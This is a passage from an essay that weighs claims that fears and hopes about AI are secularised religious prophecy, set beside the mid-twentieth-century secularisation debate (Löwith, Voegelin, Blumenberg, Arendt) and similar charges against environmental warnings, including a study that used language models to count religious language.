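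Her example of existential despair came from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence whose goal was to end suffering might punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. If he was right, reading the argument put a person at risk, so people called the imagined machine Roko's Basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Forum members themselves compared it to sermons about hell.

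The Basilisk resembles religion because it judges people and punishes them for failing to serve it. The machine in the usual warning about AI judges nobody, so the Basilisk is a poor guide to that warning. Anxiety is also a weak test of whether a belief is religious, since people who think the dam above them is cracked are anxious whether or not they are right.

### Whose world is ending

The last article in the same symposium, *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (Ali 2019), attacks Geraci for writing about "our" religious concerns as if they were everyone's. Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, went through several of Geraci's works and found only two references to race. He also complains that Islam appears in them as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial humans, but never as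 the enemy against which medieval Christians defined themselves. For example, the twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, whose scheme of history in three ages shaped much of later apocalyptic thought, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist figure.

Ali's own account starts from what he calls White Crisis, in which white dominance is increasingly challenged and white people experience this as a threat. By "the world" he means the racial and colonial order that took shape after 1492, so the end of the world is primarily the end of that order. He thinks Europeans have repeatedly redrawn the line between themselves and others, first as Christians, then as Europeans, then as white. As more people win recognition as human, the line moves again, to separate humans from transhumans. Ali calls this series of updates "algorithmic racism". In his view, fear of AI catastrophe is part of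 it and serves as a strategy for keeping power, though the strategy may be "merely rhetorical".

Geraci and Robinson praised the criticism warmly and accepted that race was missing from Geraci's analysis. Ali's own thesis, that White Crisis contributes to the fear, is much harder to support. He cites earlier work on how white, male and Western the AI futurists are, and mentions a 2017 issue of *Wired* in which all six of the people pictured as humanity's guardians were white Europeans. This is evidence about who had a platform. Supporting the thesis would take more, such as a link between people's racial anxieties and their estimates of the danger. Ali claims only that White Crisis is one cause among several, which makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to test.

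### Prophets who do not know they are prophets

Lagerkvist and colleagues turned from the hopeful books to the gloomier talk of recent years. They call their unconscious template "prophetic memory", drawing on the memory scholar Astrid Erll. Erll describes patterns that most of a society keeps reusing without intending to or noticing, and thinks a pattern nobody has exposed is likely to keep repeating.

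The researchers started with people prominent in the international press in 2023. They searched for texts that combined AI with the apocalypse, doomsday scenarios or end times, and followed leads to other texts from the previous decade and from 2024. They also relied on intuition to pick texts that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to examine, and they say they did not aim to cover everything.

One of their readings concerns the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned in *Nexus* (2024) that AI, if people mishandle it, might put out "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in utter darkness. Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this with Jeremiah 4, where the prophet sees chaos on the earth and no light in the heavens, and finds that the people and birds have gone. Jeremiah is recalling the start of Genesis, where God brings light to a dark chaos. Lagerkvist and colleagues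 argue that Harari's image evokes the same lifeless world. They also find a similar hope in both writers. When a biblical prophet spoke, even about destruction, it meant that God still cared about the people and that some might escape. Harari thinks that humans can still keep control of AI, which for Lagerkvist and colleagues echoes the verse in Genesis that gives humans dominion over the earth.

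Harari is quite possibly echoing the biblical passage, since he grew up in a country where schools teach the Hebrew Bible. But light is also one of the most common metaphors for consciousness, so anyone describing a universe without minds might well call it dark. The two passages also end differently. In the verse after those that Lagerkvist and colleagues quote, God promises not to make a full end, while nothing in Harari's image suggests that the light would come back.

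Lagerkvist and colleagues also compare Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to an ancient seer. In 2022 the investor Reid Hoffman asked Altman what businesses people could build on large language models. Altman guessed that, with the models "we'll see in the coming years", Google's search engine would face a serious challenge for the first time. Lagerkvist and colleagues draw the comparison from the words "we'll see"; two of the Hebrew titles for a prophet, *rō'eh* and *ḥōzeh*, come from verbs of seeing. They concede that the phrase may sound commonplace, but reply that what matters is who says it, because people expect Altman to see further than an ordinary citizen.

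This reply gives up most of the textual evidence. If anyone could have said the sentence, then Altman resembles a prophet because of his position, and the head of a central bank has much the same position when talking about inflation. The remark was also an ordinary commercial forecast, with no doom or salvation in it. Lagerkvist and colleagues face a similar difficulty because biblical prophets spoke on behalf of a deity and AI leaders do not. They suggest that knowledge gained through long study of technology is also, in a sense, an external source, but that standard would make every expert a prophet.

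Geraci disagrees with them about whether the borrowing is unconscious, at least for the writers he knows best. He told Hunger for Wholeness that he thought Moravec used religious language deliberately, and that Kurzweil, who has spoken to Unitarian Universalist congregations, was fairly comfortable with the parallel. Lagerkvist and colleagues include Kurzweil in their list of AI prophets.

### God's absolute power and the unaligned machine

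Moynihan draws the most specific parallel, which is more about the feared machine than the people who warn about it. Medieval scholastic philosophers tended to think there was a demonstrable reason for everything being as it is. Some theologians objected that this limited God, who must have been free to make things differently. The objection began among the Ashʿarites, a school of Islamic theology, and reached its most radical form among Franciscans such as William of Ockham.

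These theologians distinguished two kinds of divine power to protect God's freedom. His ordered power covers what he actually does, given that he does not act immorally or revoke the laws of nature, while his absolute power covers everything he could do. They then began to imagine the disturbing things a being with absolute power might do to matter and to human minds. Moynihan mentions historians who argue that fear of such a being drove Descartes to look for something that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make him wrong about, and to find it in the fact that he was thinking.

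Moynihan compares absolute power to an unaligned superintelligence and ordered power to an aligned one. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal, is likewise enormously powerful and indifferent to virtue or vice. He also compares the accelerationists to the medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, who believed that God was beyond all moral restraint and concluded that they could become godlike by throwing off restraint themselves.

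The two debates have a similar structure but very different aims. The theologians stressed God's absolute power because they thought it wrong for human reason to set limits on him, whereas AI safety researchers discuss the powers of a superintelligence to find limits that would hold. A believer could also trust God to keep to the order he had chosen, but nobody has grounds to trust an unaligned machine in that way. Unlike the theologians' God, a superintelligence would also have to obey the laws of physics, however capable it was.

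The similarity also does not show that one idea descends from the other. Moynihan argues that each generation builds on ideas it inherits, which is surely right, but he does not trace a line of readers from Ockham to the people who invented the paperclip maximiser. The idea could have arisen independently, since anyone who thinks about an agent much stronger than themselves, including the subjects of an absolute king, will eventually wonder what it could do if it stopped restraining itself.

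### How the texts were chosen

Geraci chose books that promised immortality through machines, and Lagerkvist and colleagues searched for the word "apocalypse", so both were bound to find apocalyptic themes. This is a reasonable way to study how a theme works, and neither study claims to be a random sample. But while a close reading can show that two texts share a motif, it can't show how common the motif is, or where it came from, without some attention to the texts that the scholar left out. This becomes a problem when someone cites such work as evidence that concern about AI in general is religious, because the search would have missed a technical paper that gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and never mentions the end times.

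Neither study compares warnings about AI with warnings about other dangers. One could take statements about AI, pandemics, volcanoes and financial crises, remove the names and subjects, and ask biblical scholars to mark the prophetic features in each. Much higher scores for the AI statements would be good evidence that warnings about AI are distinctive. If the other statements scored just as high, the more likely explanation would be that people who warn of disasters tend to sound alike.

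A further problem is that almost anything seems to confirm the unconscious template. Lagerkvist and colleagues count words of doom, words of salvation, and mixtures of the two as prophetic, since biblical prophets produced all three. They also count Harari's explicit denial that he is a prophet, because the prophet Amos told the authorities "I am no prophet" before explaining that God had sent him anyway. If AI leaders fit the template whether they claim the role or refuse it, it is hard to think of anything they could say that would count against it.

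The idea could still be made testable. If people absorb the template from a culture shaped by the Bible, those who grew up elsewhere should show less of it. One test would be to compare Chinese, Indian and American researchers who all think AI could cause extinction, though many of them have read the same books in English. Geraci's contrast with Japan is the closest any of these scholars has come to such a test, but it concerned robots rather than catastrophe.

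### Whether they think the forecasts are false

Most of these scholars do not say that the warnings are wrong. Moynihan is the most explicit, calling the risks very real. Lagerkvist and colleagues want the AI industry's story to have less influence on the public, but they leave open whether it is accurate. They close with the biblical tests for a false prophet, one of which is that his predictions fail, and remark that people will be able to recognize the true AI prophets only if and when their predictions come true. Singler thinks that asking only whether a prediction comes true would miss what it reveals about how people see themselves and their society.

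Ali comes closer to dismissing the concern. He has some sympathy for critics who call the subject a distraction, and he suspects that the real threat may be technology that enhances a privileged few. He argues that people should judge the plausibility of the superintelligence scenario politically and not scientifically, though political judgment is ill-suited to working out what a machine could do. He does not argue that a superintelligence would be harmless.

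Geraci does treat the religious parallels as a reason for doubt, but about the promises made for AI rather than the warnings. His 2010 article set aside whether these ideas were accurate, since they influence public life either way. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), however, he wrote that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He immediately softened this by conceding that Moravec and Kurzweil rely on measured trends in computing, which are at least better evidence than a vision in the night. He also objected on non-religious grounds that exponential growth can't go on forever, resources run out, and extrapolation leaves out surprises. His example of what AI could do at the time was software that suggests short replies to emails. AI systems have since gone far beyond that, while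 nobody has uploaded a mind, so the two promises he doubted together have fared very differently.

Geraci has not extended the inference to warnings of extinction. The publisher's description of his *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026) lists AI with asteroids, nuclear war and climate change among the things that make the universe dangerous. According to the description, Geraci objects to the futurists' answer that only extraordinary investment in technology can save humanity, and he asks for a more "responsible myth" to guide people through the dangers.

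## Progress and revolution as religion in secular form

Geraci and Moynihan both suggest that some ideas about AI descend from Christian ones. In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and historians argued over a broader version of this claim, applied to belief in progress, communism and Nazism. They produced both the standard form of the claim and the most careful reply to it.

The comparison of revolution to religion goes back at least to 1791, when Edmund Burke, the best-known British critic of the French Revolution, called it a revolution of doctrine and said the last such revolution in Europe had been the Reformation. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1856 that the French Revolution had spread like a religion, by preaching, and likened its soldiers and apostles to those of Islam. Both men were mainly describing how revolutionaries behaved. After 1945 several writers went further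 and argued that the ideas themselves were Christian ones with God taken out.

### Löwith's argument about progress

Karl Löwith was a German philosopher of Jewish descent who had fled the Nazis and taught at a seminary in Connecticut. In *Meaning in History*, Löwith (1949) works backwards from the nineteenth-century historian Jacob Burckhardt through Marx, Voltaire and Augustine to the Bible, looking for the older assumption behind each newer theory.

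Löwith gives the argument in brief in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, mainly by comparing two French books. In 1681 Bishop Bossuet published a history of the world, from the Creation to Charlemagne, in which God directs events. Voltaire's history of 1756 began at Charlemagne and replaced providence with human will and reason. Voltaire at first intended to continue Bossuet's work, but ended up refuting the traditional view of history. Löwith thinks the idea of progress still kept the most important part of that view, the assumption that history as a whole is heading toward a future fulfilment.

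The ancient Greeks did not assume this. The historian Polybius came closest, since he described events as leading up to Rome's domination of the world. But he also thought that constitutions grow and decay in a natural cycle, and that Rome would decline too. He admired the general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day fall as well.

Löwith's argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

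1. People can see history as a single movement with a meaning only if they suppose that it is moving towards a goal in the future.
2. Greek and Roman thinkers did not suppose this. They took the regular cycles of nature as their pattern for history.
3. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians introduced the supposition, through their faith in a coming judgement and salvation.
4. Modern believers in progress suppose it too, although they no longer expect God to bring the goal about.
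5. So the belief in progress is Jewish and Christian expectation in secular form.

Löwith also concluded that the modern view of history is confused. Christians had a reason for their hope because they thought God had promised to fulfil it. Someone who keeps the hope but stops believing in God no longer has that reason. Historical events can't supply another, since nobody would search for the meaning of history if events already showed it. The publisher's summary of *Meaning in History* describes modern man as seeing with one eye of faith and one of reason.

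Löwith's argument is good against anyone who thinks that history guarantees a happy ending, but it has a gap as an account of where the belief in progress came from. The premises establish that Jews and Christians held the assumption first. The conclusion also requires that modern thinkers could not have reached it in some other way. Löwith supplies this step by treating cycles and movement towards a goal as more or less the only two approaches to history, so that anyone who rejects cycles counts as an heir of the prophets. But a person who expects medicine to improve over the next fifty years, because it improved over the last fifty, believes in neither a cycle nor a goal.

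### From progress to totalitarian politics

Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who had fled Vienna in 1938, applied a similar argument to politics in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). In his account, orthodox Christians placed the final fulfilment beyond history, and their faith gave them no certainty about it. He thought that many people found this uncertainty unbearable and looked for a fulfilment they could see and bring about. He traced this search back to Joachim of Fiore, who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit, the last of which was still to come. Voegelin thought modern movements took from Joachim the idea of a third and final age, along with a leader who opens it, a prophet who understands the course of history, and a community of perfected people who need no institutions. He found the third age in the historical stages of Auguste Comte and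 Marx, and in the name "Third Reich".

Voegelin called the mistake "immanentizing the eschaton", or trying to produce within history an end that belongs beyond it. American conservatives later printed the phrase on badges, and Gilman borrowed it for the title of his essay on AI. Voegelin called the whole tendency Gnosticism, after ancient sects that promised salvation through secret knowledge. The name was an odd choice, since most ancient Gnostics wanted to escape the world rather than perfect it. His category also included Puritans, liberals, positivists, communists and Nazis, which made it too broad to explain much about any of them. Voegelin later conceded that Gnosticism was only one of several sources, and added Jewish apocalyptic to the list.

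In the early editions of *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, his study of medieval sects, Cohn argued that Nazis and communists had revived the sects' apocalyptic story in scientific-sounding terms. In this story, a chosen group (the Aryan race or the proletariat) would fight a last battle against a corrupt enemy (the Jews or the bourgeoisie) and then inherit a purified world.

According to Cohn, this story appealed most in the Middle Ages to poor people without a secure place in society, in regions where trade and industry had broken up the old village life. His explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the modern movements inherited the story. If uprooted and frightened people tend to produce such fantasies, Germans and Russians in the twentieth century could have produced them afresh. Friedrich Engels did write a book in praise of Thomas Müntzer, the apocalyptic preacher who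 joined the German peasants' revolt of 1525. But it appeared in 1850, two years after Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto*, so Engels may have been claiming Müntzer as a forerunner of beliefs he already had.

The liberal French sociologist Raymond Aron was more careful. In 1944 he used the term "secular religion" for doctrines that take the place of a lost faith and promise salvation on earth in a future social order. In *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955), he asked why so many French intellectuals were merciless about the faults of democracies but indulgent about Soviet crimes. The title turns Marx's remark about religion against Marxists. Part of Aron's answer was that these intellectuals had made the proletariat into a collective saviour, whose suffering qualified it to redeem everyone else.

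Aron did not think Marxism had always worked like a religion. Marxists in the older socialist parties were content to call religion a private matter and concentrate on reorganising the economy. In his account, communists turned their ideology into a dogma through the cult of the party, the state's control over the interpretation of doctrine, and the discipline they imposed on militants. This is mostly a claim about behaviour, so evidence about how communist parties operated can support it whether or not communism descends from medieval religious movements. Aron also objected on economic grounds that workers in the West were becoming better off without a revolution, and that objection does not depend on whether communists behaved like believers.

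In *Black Mass* (2007), the British philosopher John Gray, who had once supported Margaret Thatcher, used the argument against his former allies. Drawing heavily on Cohn, he called modern politics a chapter in the history of religion. He included the hope that free markets would spread across the world, and the American neoconservatives' expectation that invading Iraq would start a democratic transformation of the Middle East. The comparison fits the few people who expected such a transformation. But others supported the war because they feared Iraqi weapons or wanted to stay close to Washington. Planners can also overestimate what an army will achieve without having inherited any hope of the millennium, and generals have expected quick victories in unideological wars too.

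### Who has used the argument, and for what

These writers wanted different things. Conservatives who followed Voegelin used the argument against revolution and ambitious social planning. Aron used it against totalitarianism while continuing to believe in gradual reform. Gray used it against liberals who believe in reform much as Aron did. In his later work, Löwith increasingly preferred the Stoics' picture of an eternal, cyclical cosmos to either Christianity or the belief in progress.

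The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, wrote in 1922 that all the significant concepts of the modern theory of the state are secularised theological concepts. He saw nothing embarrassing in this origin. He compared the state of emergency, in which a ruler suspends the law, to a miracle, in which God suspends the order of nature, and this gave the sovereign some of God's dignity.

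So an idea's religious origins can make it look better or worse, depending on what one already thinks of the religion. A Christian may regard communism as a corrupt copy of something true, while an atheist may see it as a new version of an old error. Neither conclusion follows from the history alone, and a critic who calls an idea false merely because of its origin commits the genetic fallacy.

### Blumenberg's reply

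Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, attacked the historical claim itself, first at a congress in 1962 and then in a long book. *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (Blumenberg 1983, the English translation of the second edition) begins by distinguishing two uses of the word "secularization". One describes a decline, such as a fall in the number of villagers who meet their obligations to the church. The other asserts that one thing is the secularised form of another. Blumenberg collected far-fetched examples of the second use. Scholars had called the university examination a secularised Last Judgement and had derived the dandy from the Christian saint.

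"Secularization" was also a legal term for the seizure of church property, as when German princes divided up bishoprics among themselves in 1803. Blumenberg thought that people who call progress a secularized hope of salvation are alleging a similar seizure, whether they mean to or not. He asked them to prove it by identifying the property, showing that it originally belonged to Christianity, and showing that someone else took it.

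He argued that the case fails on each count. Christians expected God to intervene in history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect improvement to come from what people are already doing. The two expectations also differ in mood. The first Christians prayed for their Lord to come, but by about the year 200 the Church was praying for the end to be delayed, and for most of the centuries that followed Christians feared it more than they looked forward to it. It is hard to see how this dread of an ending could have become confidence about a future without one.

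A defender of Löwith could say that progress descends from providence, God's steady care for the world, rather than from the Last Judgement. Blumenberg answered that Christians had borrowed providence from Greek philosophy, chiefly from the Stoics, whom early modern writers could read directly. He also argued that no outsider took the expectation of the end away from the Church, because Christians changed it themselves when the end failed to arrive. Paul and John taught that the decisive events for salvation had already happened, and the Church settled into a world that was evidently going to last.

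Blumenberg also gave a rival account of where the idea of progress came from. Astronomers had learned that comparing observations over very long periods improved their accuracy, so knowledge could grow in ways that no one would see in a single lifetime. Descartes and others proposed a method that any competent person could take up and continue. French writers in the seventeenth century argued over whether modern authors could equal the ancients, and some decided they could. People then extended the idea of progress from science and literature to technology and society, and eventually to history as a whole.

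On this account, even the endlessness of progress has a modest explanation. Descartes hoped to complete physics, medicine and ethics within his own lifetime, and people spread the work over an unlimited future only after such hopes had failed. Blumenberg called this a form of resignation, whereas Löwith's followers could say that the moderns had transferred God's infinity to history.

Blumenberg uses his theory of reoccupation to explain why Hegel and Comte claimed to know the pattern of all history, although the idea of progress had begun so modestly. He argues that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an account of history as a whole, from the Creation to the Judgement. When they stopped believing the Christian account, they still felt that there ought to be one, so they stretched the idea of progress, a reasonable generalisation about science, into a law of universal history that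 the evidence had never supported. Because this new idea played the same role as the Christian one, it looked like the same idea.

Suppose a dentist opens a surgery in a disused chapel. The surgery has the chapel's tall windows and awkward shape, and knowing the building's history helps a visitor understand the rooms. That history does not mean that dentistry is a kind of worship, or that the dentist took it from the clergy.

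Blumenberg thought that the early Christians had been in the same position. Greek philosophers had long been asking about the structure of the cosmos, and the Christians felt obliged to answer these questions, though the Bible hardly raises them. The Church Fathers also accused the philosophers of stealing from Scripture, which is roughly what Löwith would later say about Voltaire. Bishop Ambrose of Milan, for example, asked where else the Stoics could have got their doctrine that the cosmos exists for the sake of man.

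### How much of Löwith survives

Blumenberg probably separates progress from prophecy too sharply. Francis Bacon did as much as anyone to present science as a shared enterprise that would improve human life, and the title page of his *Great Instauration* (1620) carries a verse from the apocalyptic Book of Daniel foretelling that many will travel and knowledge will increase. Blumenberg knew that Bacon hoped to recover paradise, but denied that such cases prove secularisation. He was right that a quotation on a title page doesn't show where Bacon's confidence came from, but it does suggest that Bacon's hope for science and his religious hope supported each other.

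Reoccupation is also difficult to test, because a historian can find an "empty place" behind almost any ambitious theory. Blumenberg conceded quite a lot to Löwith by agreeing that the modern age is unthinkable without Christianity, and that Hegel and Comte were answering a question they had inherited from it. The philosopher Odo Marquard annoyed Blumenberg by telling him that he had supplied the secularisation thesis with its only remaining defence.

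Some of the disagreement disappears if Löwith was asking what anyone who believes history has a goal must presuppose, more than which thinkers influenced which. The logical point still holds against Hegel and Comte, who needed something like providence and could not justify it. It does not apply to someone who expects further improvement because there has been improvement before and can explain what caused it.

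Moynihan prefers Blumenberg's account to Löwith's, and draws on it when he warns that people stretch sensible ideas about AI to meet religious needs. For example, someone might argue soundly that a powerful machine with the wrong goals could kill people, and then claim that this machine will determine whether the universe ever had a point. Blumenberg's account allows a reader to reject the second claim and keep the first, whereas Löwith's would make the first suspect too.

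### Arendt on role and substance

In the summer of 1953, Harvard held a conference on whether the struggle between the free world and communism was basically religious. Hannah Arendt, who had published *The Origins of Totalitarianism* two years earlier, argued in *Religion and Politics* (1953) that it was not. She objected mainly to social scientists who called communism a religion because it did for its followers what religion does for believers. By the same reasoning, she wrote, she could call the heel of her shoe a hammer because she used it to drive nails into the wall. She argued that these social scientists could call communism a religion only because they had stopped asking what communists or believers actually thought.

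Arendt took another comparison from Engels, who had said that calling atheism a religion makes about as much sense as calling chemistry a kind of alchemy that lacks the philosopher's stone. Neither side in the Cold War described its own cause as a religion, and communists took some care not to have theirs mistaken for one. When the Catholic Church excommunicated communists, they did not respond in kind. They persecuted believers, but they also closed chess clubs and reopened them under party control, because playing chess for its own sake challenged the official ideology. In the 1930s a follower of Trotsky was in more danger in Soviet territory than a priest. Arendt concluded that the regime objected to all independent activity and did not see religion as a special rival.

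In a book review of the same year, Arendt considered the claim that Marx's classless society is a secularised Kingdom of God. She left open whether this was historically true. She objected that people who used the claim to defend traditional religion assumed that nobody can live without some religion, and so ended up calling even hostility to religion religious. No counterexample can refute that assumption, because whatever unbelievers care about most will count as their religion.

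Arendt's objection is strongest against people who infer something about a doctrine's content from its role, but she was perhaps too quick to dismiss the study of roles altogether. Someone who only wants to drive in a nail has good reason to group shoe heels with hammers. Likewise, a sociologist who asks how party members coped when Marx's predictions failed may learn a lot from sects whose prophecies failed. But the sociologist can't learn from those sects whether Marx's predictions were reasonable or whether he got them from the Bible.

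### What would show that a belief descends from religion

Historians can sometimes show descent beyond serious doubt. Cohn's later book *Warrant for Genocide* (1967) did so for the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world that the Nazis used as propaganda. The forger copied many passages from an 1864 French satire that attacked Napoleon III and had nothing to do with Jews. The wording matches, and the dates show which text came first.

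Most beliefs leave no such trail, but a historian can still look for a feature so specific that two people are unlikely to have come up with it independently. The hope that life will get better is too common. A scheme of three ages with the last about to begin is a stronger candidate, though people divide many things into three. The historian must also check that the feature originated in religion. Religion may have taken it from a source that modern writers could also have used, as happened with Stoic providence.

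Showing that a secular movement inherited religious ideas requires evidence of how those ideas reached it, and for part of the European left such evidence exists. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), the German dramatist Gotthold Lessing praised certain enthusiasts of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, influenced by Joachim of Fiore, who had awaited a new eternal gospel. He said their only mistake was to think it was close. Followers of the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon later translated Lessing's essay. This is much better evidence of inheritance than the resemblance between Joachim's third age and the Nazis' Third Reich.

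Even a documented route from a religious idea to a secular belief may not explain why anyone held the belief. People often have an old reason and a new one for the same opinion, and the new one may be enough by itself. A historian has to ask whether they would have held the opinion without the old reason. If astronomers' successes would have been enough to persuade seventeenth-century readers that knowledge accumulates, the idea's biblical origin explains little about why they believed it.

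The same questions apply to AI, and the answers may differ between the fear and the hope. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Much of the present fear depends on this argument. A historian who traces the fear to the Book of Revelation would have to show that Good or his readers accepted it because of a religious expectation, not because designing machines is an intellectual task.

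The hope that technology will let people transcend their nature looks easier to trace. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", had been calling for a religion based on evolution since the 1920s, about twenty years before he met the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin. The two became friends, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's best-known book.

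## The same charge against environmental warnings

Environmental warnings are the closest precedent for the argument about AI. Critics called many of them religious, and enough time has passed to see how some turned out, since they often came with numbers and dates. By contrast, no event can settle Löwith and Blumenberg's argument about whether history has a goal. Some editorials already make the comparison with environmental warnings, listing AI after climate as the next false alarm.

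### A church of the environment

The best-known version of the charge comes from the novelist Michael Crichton (2003). In *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club*, a speech given in San Francisco, he said that people can't do without religion, and that if they suppress it in one form it comes back in another. He thought that among urban atheists it had come back as environmentalism. In his account of the environmentalist story, people once lived in an Eden of unity with nature, then ate from the tree of knowledge and fell into pollution. A judgement day is coming, only sustainability can save them, and organic food serves as the communion wafer.

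Crichton spent much of the speech arguing that Eden never existed. He pointed to plagues, infant deaths and constant warfare among early peoples. This is a good answer to anyone who romanticises the past, but a forecast of global warming doesn't depend on the past having been pleasant.

Crichton distrusted environmental warnings mainly because he thought environmentalists ignored evidence. He said that religious beliefs are not troubled by facts, and he compared environmentalists to the man with a placard who changes the date when the world fails to end. He listed failed forecasts about oil, famine and species extinction. If a group never revises its forecasts, that is a reason to trust it less. But one of Crichton's own examples was of forecasters who did revise theirs. He said that the more thoughtful forecasts of world population had fallen during his lifetime from 20 billion to 15, then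 11, then 9. Demographers had lowered their numbers because they noticed that women were having fewer children.

Crichton also claimed that the evidence for global warming was far weaker than its proponents would admit, that the total ice of Antarctica was increasing, and that second-hand smoke had never harmed anyone and the US Environmental Protection Agency had always known it. The agency had classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer ten years earlier, and satellite measurements indicate that Antarctica lost more than two trillion tonnes of ice between 1992 and 2017. History News Network's *Michael Crichton, a Second-Rate Michael Moore?* (2003) criticized him for not following his own advice to be scientific. This doesn't refute the comparison with religion, but it does suggest that being good at spotting myths in a warning is little help in finding out whether the warning is true.

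The French philosopher Pascal Bruckner, in *The Fanaticism of the Apocalypse*, put more weight on the historical origins of ecological catastrophism. He traced it to the Catholic demand that people give up joy now for the sake of eternal life, and to the Marxist demand that they give up their own needs for a brighter future. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *Sinning Against The Earth* (2013), he also traced it to Gnosticism and medieval messianism, much as Voegelin and Cohn had done with communism.

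Bruckner gives a shorter version in his City Journal essay *Apocalyptic Daze*. He argues that the planet has replaced the proletariat as the victim that must be saved, that mankind as a whole has become the guilty party, and that people atone with small rituals. His best example is Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Its publicity described a time bomb under humanity, while its recommendations included changing lightbulbs and checking tyre pressure. Bruckner is right that these remedies were far too small for the danger described, but many climate campaigners who fully accept the danger make the same complaint.

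He also asserts that the language of fear has no word for "maybe", but he quotes warnings that are uncertain or conditional. The astrophysicist Martin Rees gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century, the New Zealand scientist Peter Barrett expects the end of civilisation "if we continue our present growth path", and the threat in Gore's publicity begins with "if".

The Breakthrough Institute's admiring review, *End of the World — or Decline of the West?*, repeats the book's claim that stories of environmental catastrophe, without their scientific trappings, have the same structure as the Christian apocalypse. But in the essay Bruckner says that the Christian apocalypse promised God's kingdom, while today's version promises nothing, which he thinks makes it worse. This difference counts against the resemblance claim, because the modern version lacks the salvation that Collins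 found in every ancient apocalypse.

Bruckner's essay opens with a 1941 Tintin comic in which an asteroid approaches the earth and a bearded man in a sheet bangs a gong and tells everyone to repent. The asteroid passes harmlessly. Bruckner doesn't mention that the astronomer who directs the observatory in the same comic also forecasts the end of the world. Both men were wrong, but only the astronomer had made a calculation that a colleague could have checked. Bruckner says he does not mean to minimise the real dangers, so he mostly stops short of concluding that a resemblance to religious prophecy discredits environmental warnings. Many readers who quote him do draw that conclusion.

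### Catastrophe without politics

Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, made a left-wing version of the charge in "Apocalypse Forever?" (2010). He accepted that the climate was changing dangerously but objected to the political effects of describing this as an apocalypse. In such descriptions, he argued, the victim is all of humanity and the enemy is carbon dioxide rather than any class or company. Experts and managers are supposed to deal with it through measures such as carbon markets, and nobody has to choose between rival kinds of society because the aim is to preserve the present one. Older revolutionaries expected something better after the catastrophe, whereas people who describe climate change this way warn only of disaster.

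The Swedish sociologist Carl Cassegard (2015) summarises the claim as saying that apocalyptic images now coexist with a depoliticised view of climate, where one might have expected them to radicalise people. The Occupied Times' *Fetishisms of Apocalypse* similarly complains that if the catastrophe threatens everyone, the difference between a hotel cleaner and a hedge fund manager seems to stop mattering, and so does the struggle between an indigenous group in the Amazon and the oil company on its land. According to ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025), Swyngedouw was by then arguing that the environmental apocalypse is already here for some people and unevenly distributed.

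The point about who suffers first is sound, and talk of a single human "we" hides it. The broader claim that apocalyptic talk removes conflict from politics has not held up as well. American parties have divided bitterly over climate, and in 2018 French protesters blocked roads across the country over a fuel tax. Swyngedouw could answer that these quarrels were about prices, not capitalism, but then little short of a revolution would count as evidence against his claim. His argument also gives no reason to doubt the forecasts, and his complaint about how people discuss the danger would hardly matter if there were no danger.

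### Counting religious language

Crichton and Bruckner both applied religious words to other people. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from religious language that activists use themselves. As examples, it cites research by Kyyrö, Äystö and Hjelm on opponents who describe climate activism as "the cult of Greta Thunberg", and Gürlesin's work on activists' own language in tweets by the Dutch branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion.

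The border between the two is less clear than it looks. One of Gürlesin's examples is the slogan that we borrow the earth from our children. Activists wrote it, but a scholar classified it as implicitly religious because it expresses a duty larger than the individual. That test might also count ordinary secular duties as religious, such as a pension fund's duty to its members.

Beijen and colleagues tried to measure the second kind. They collected about 886,000 sentences from the websites of nine environmental organisations, using pages that the Internet Archive had recorded between 2014 and 2024 and that were still online. Four were secular (Greenpeace, Extinction Rebellion, the World Wildlife Fund and the Rainforest Alliance). They classed the other five, including the Indigenous Environmental Network, as religious.

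They then classified every sentence in two ways. First, they checked it for religious terms from two handbooks on religion and ecology, leaving out words such as "love" and "hope" that produced too many false alarms. Second, they asked two language models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, whether it contained religious language, instructing them to ignore mere descriptions of religion.

| Share of sentences classed as religious | Term list | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 |
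|---|---|---|---|
| Secular organisations | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Religious organisations | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.4% |

The term list flagged some sentences for poor reasons, such as one from Greenpeace about the share of farmland "devoted" to raising animals. The models were inconsistent. The same sentence about Mother Earth's heartbeat appeared twelve times in the data, and GPT labelled it religious twice and Llama seven times. Both models also tended to detect organised religion more easily than reverence for nature, so they may have undercounted the sort of language that critics have in mind.

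Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that secular environmentalists talk like religious groups. By the models' count, religious groups used religious language about twenty times as often. Extinction Rebellion had the highest rate of any secular group on both models, at about 1 per cent.

The study can't settle the resemblance claim, though. The researchers classified sentences one at a time, but Crichton's story of Eden, fall and judgement could run through a whole document without any one sentence looking religious. They also had no comparison group outside environmentalism, such as banks or football clubs.

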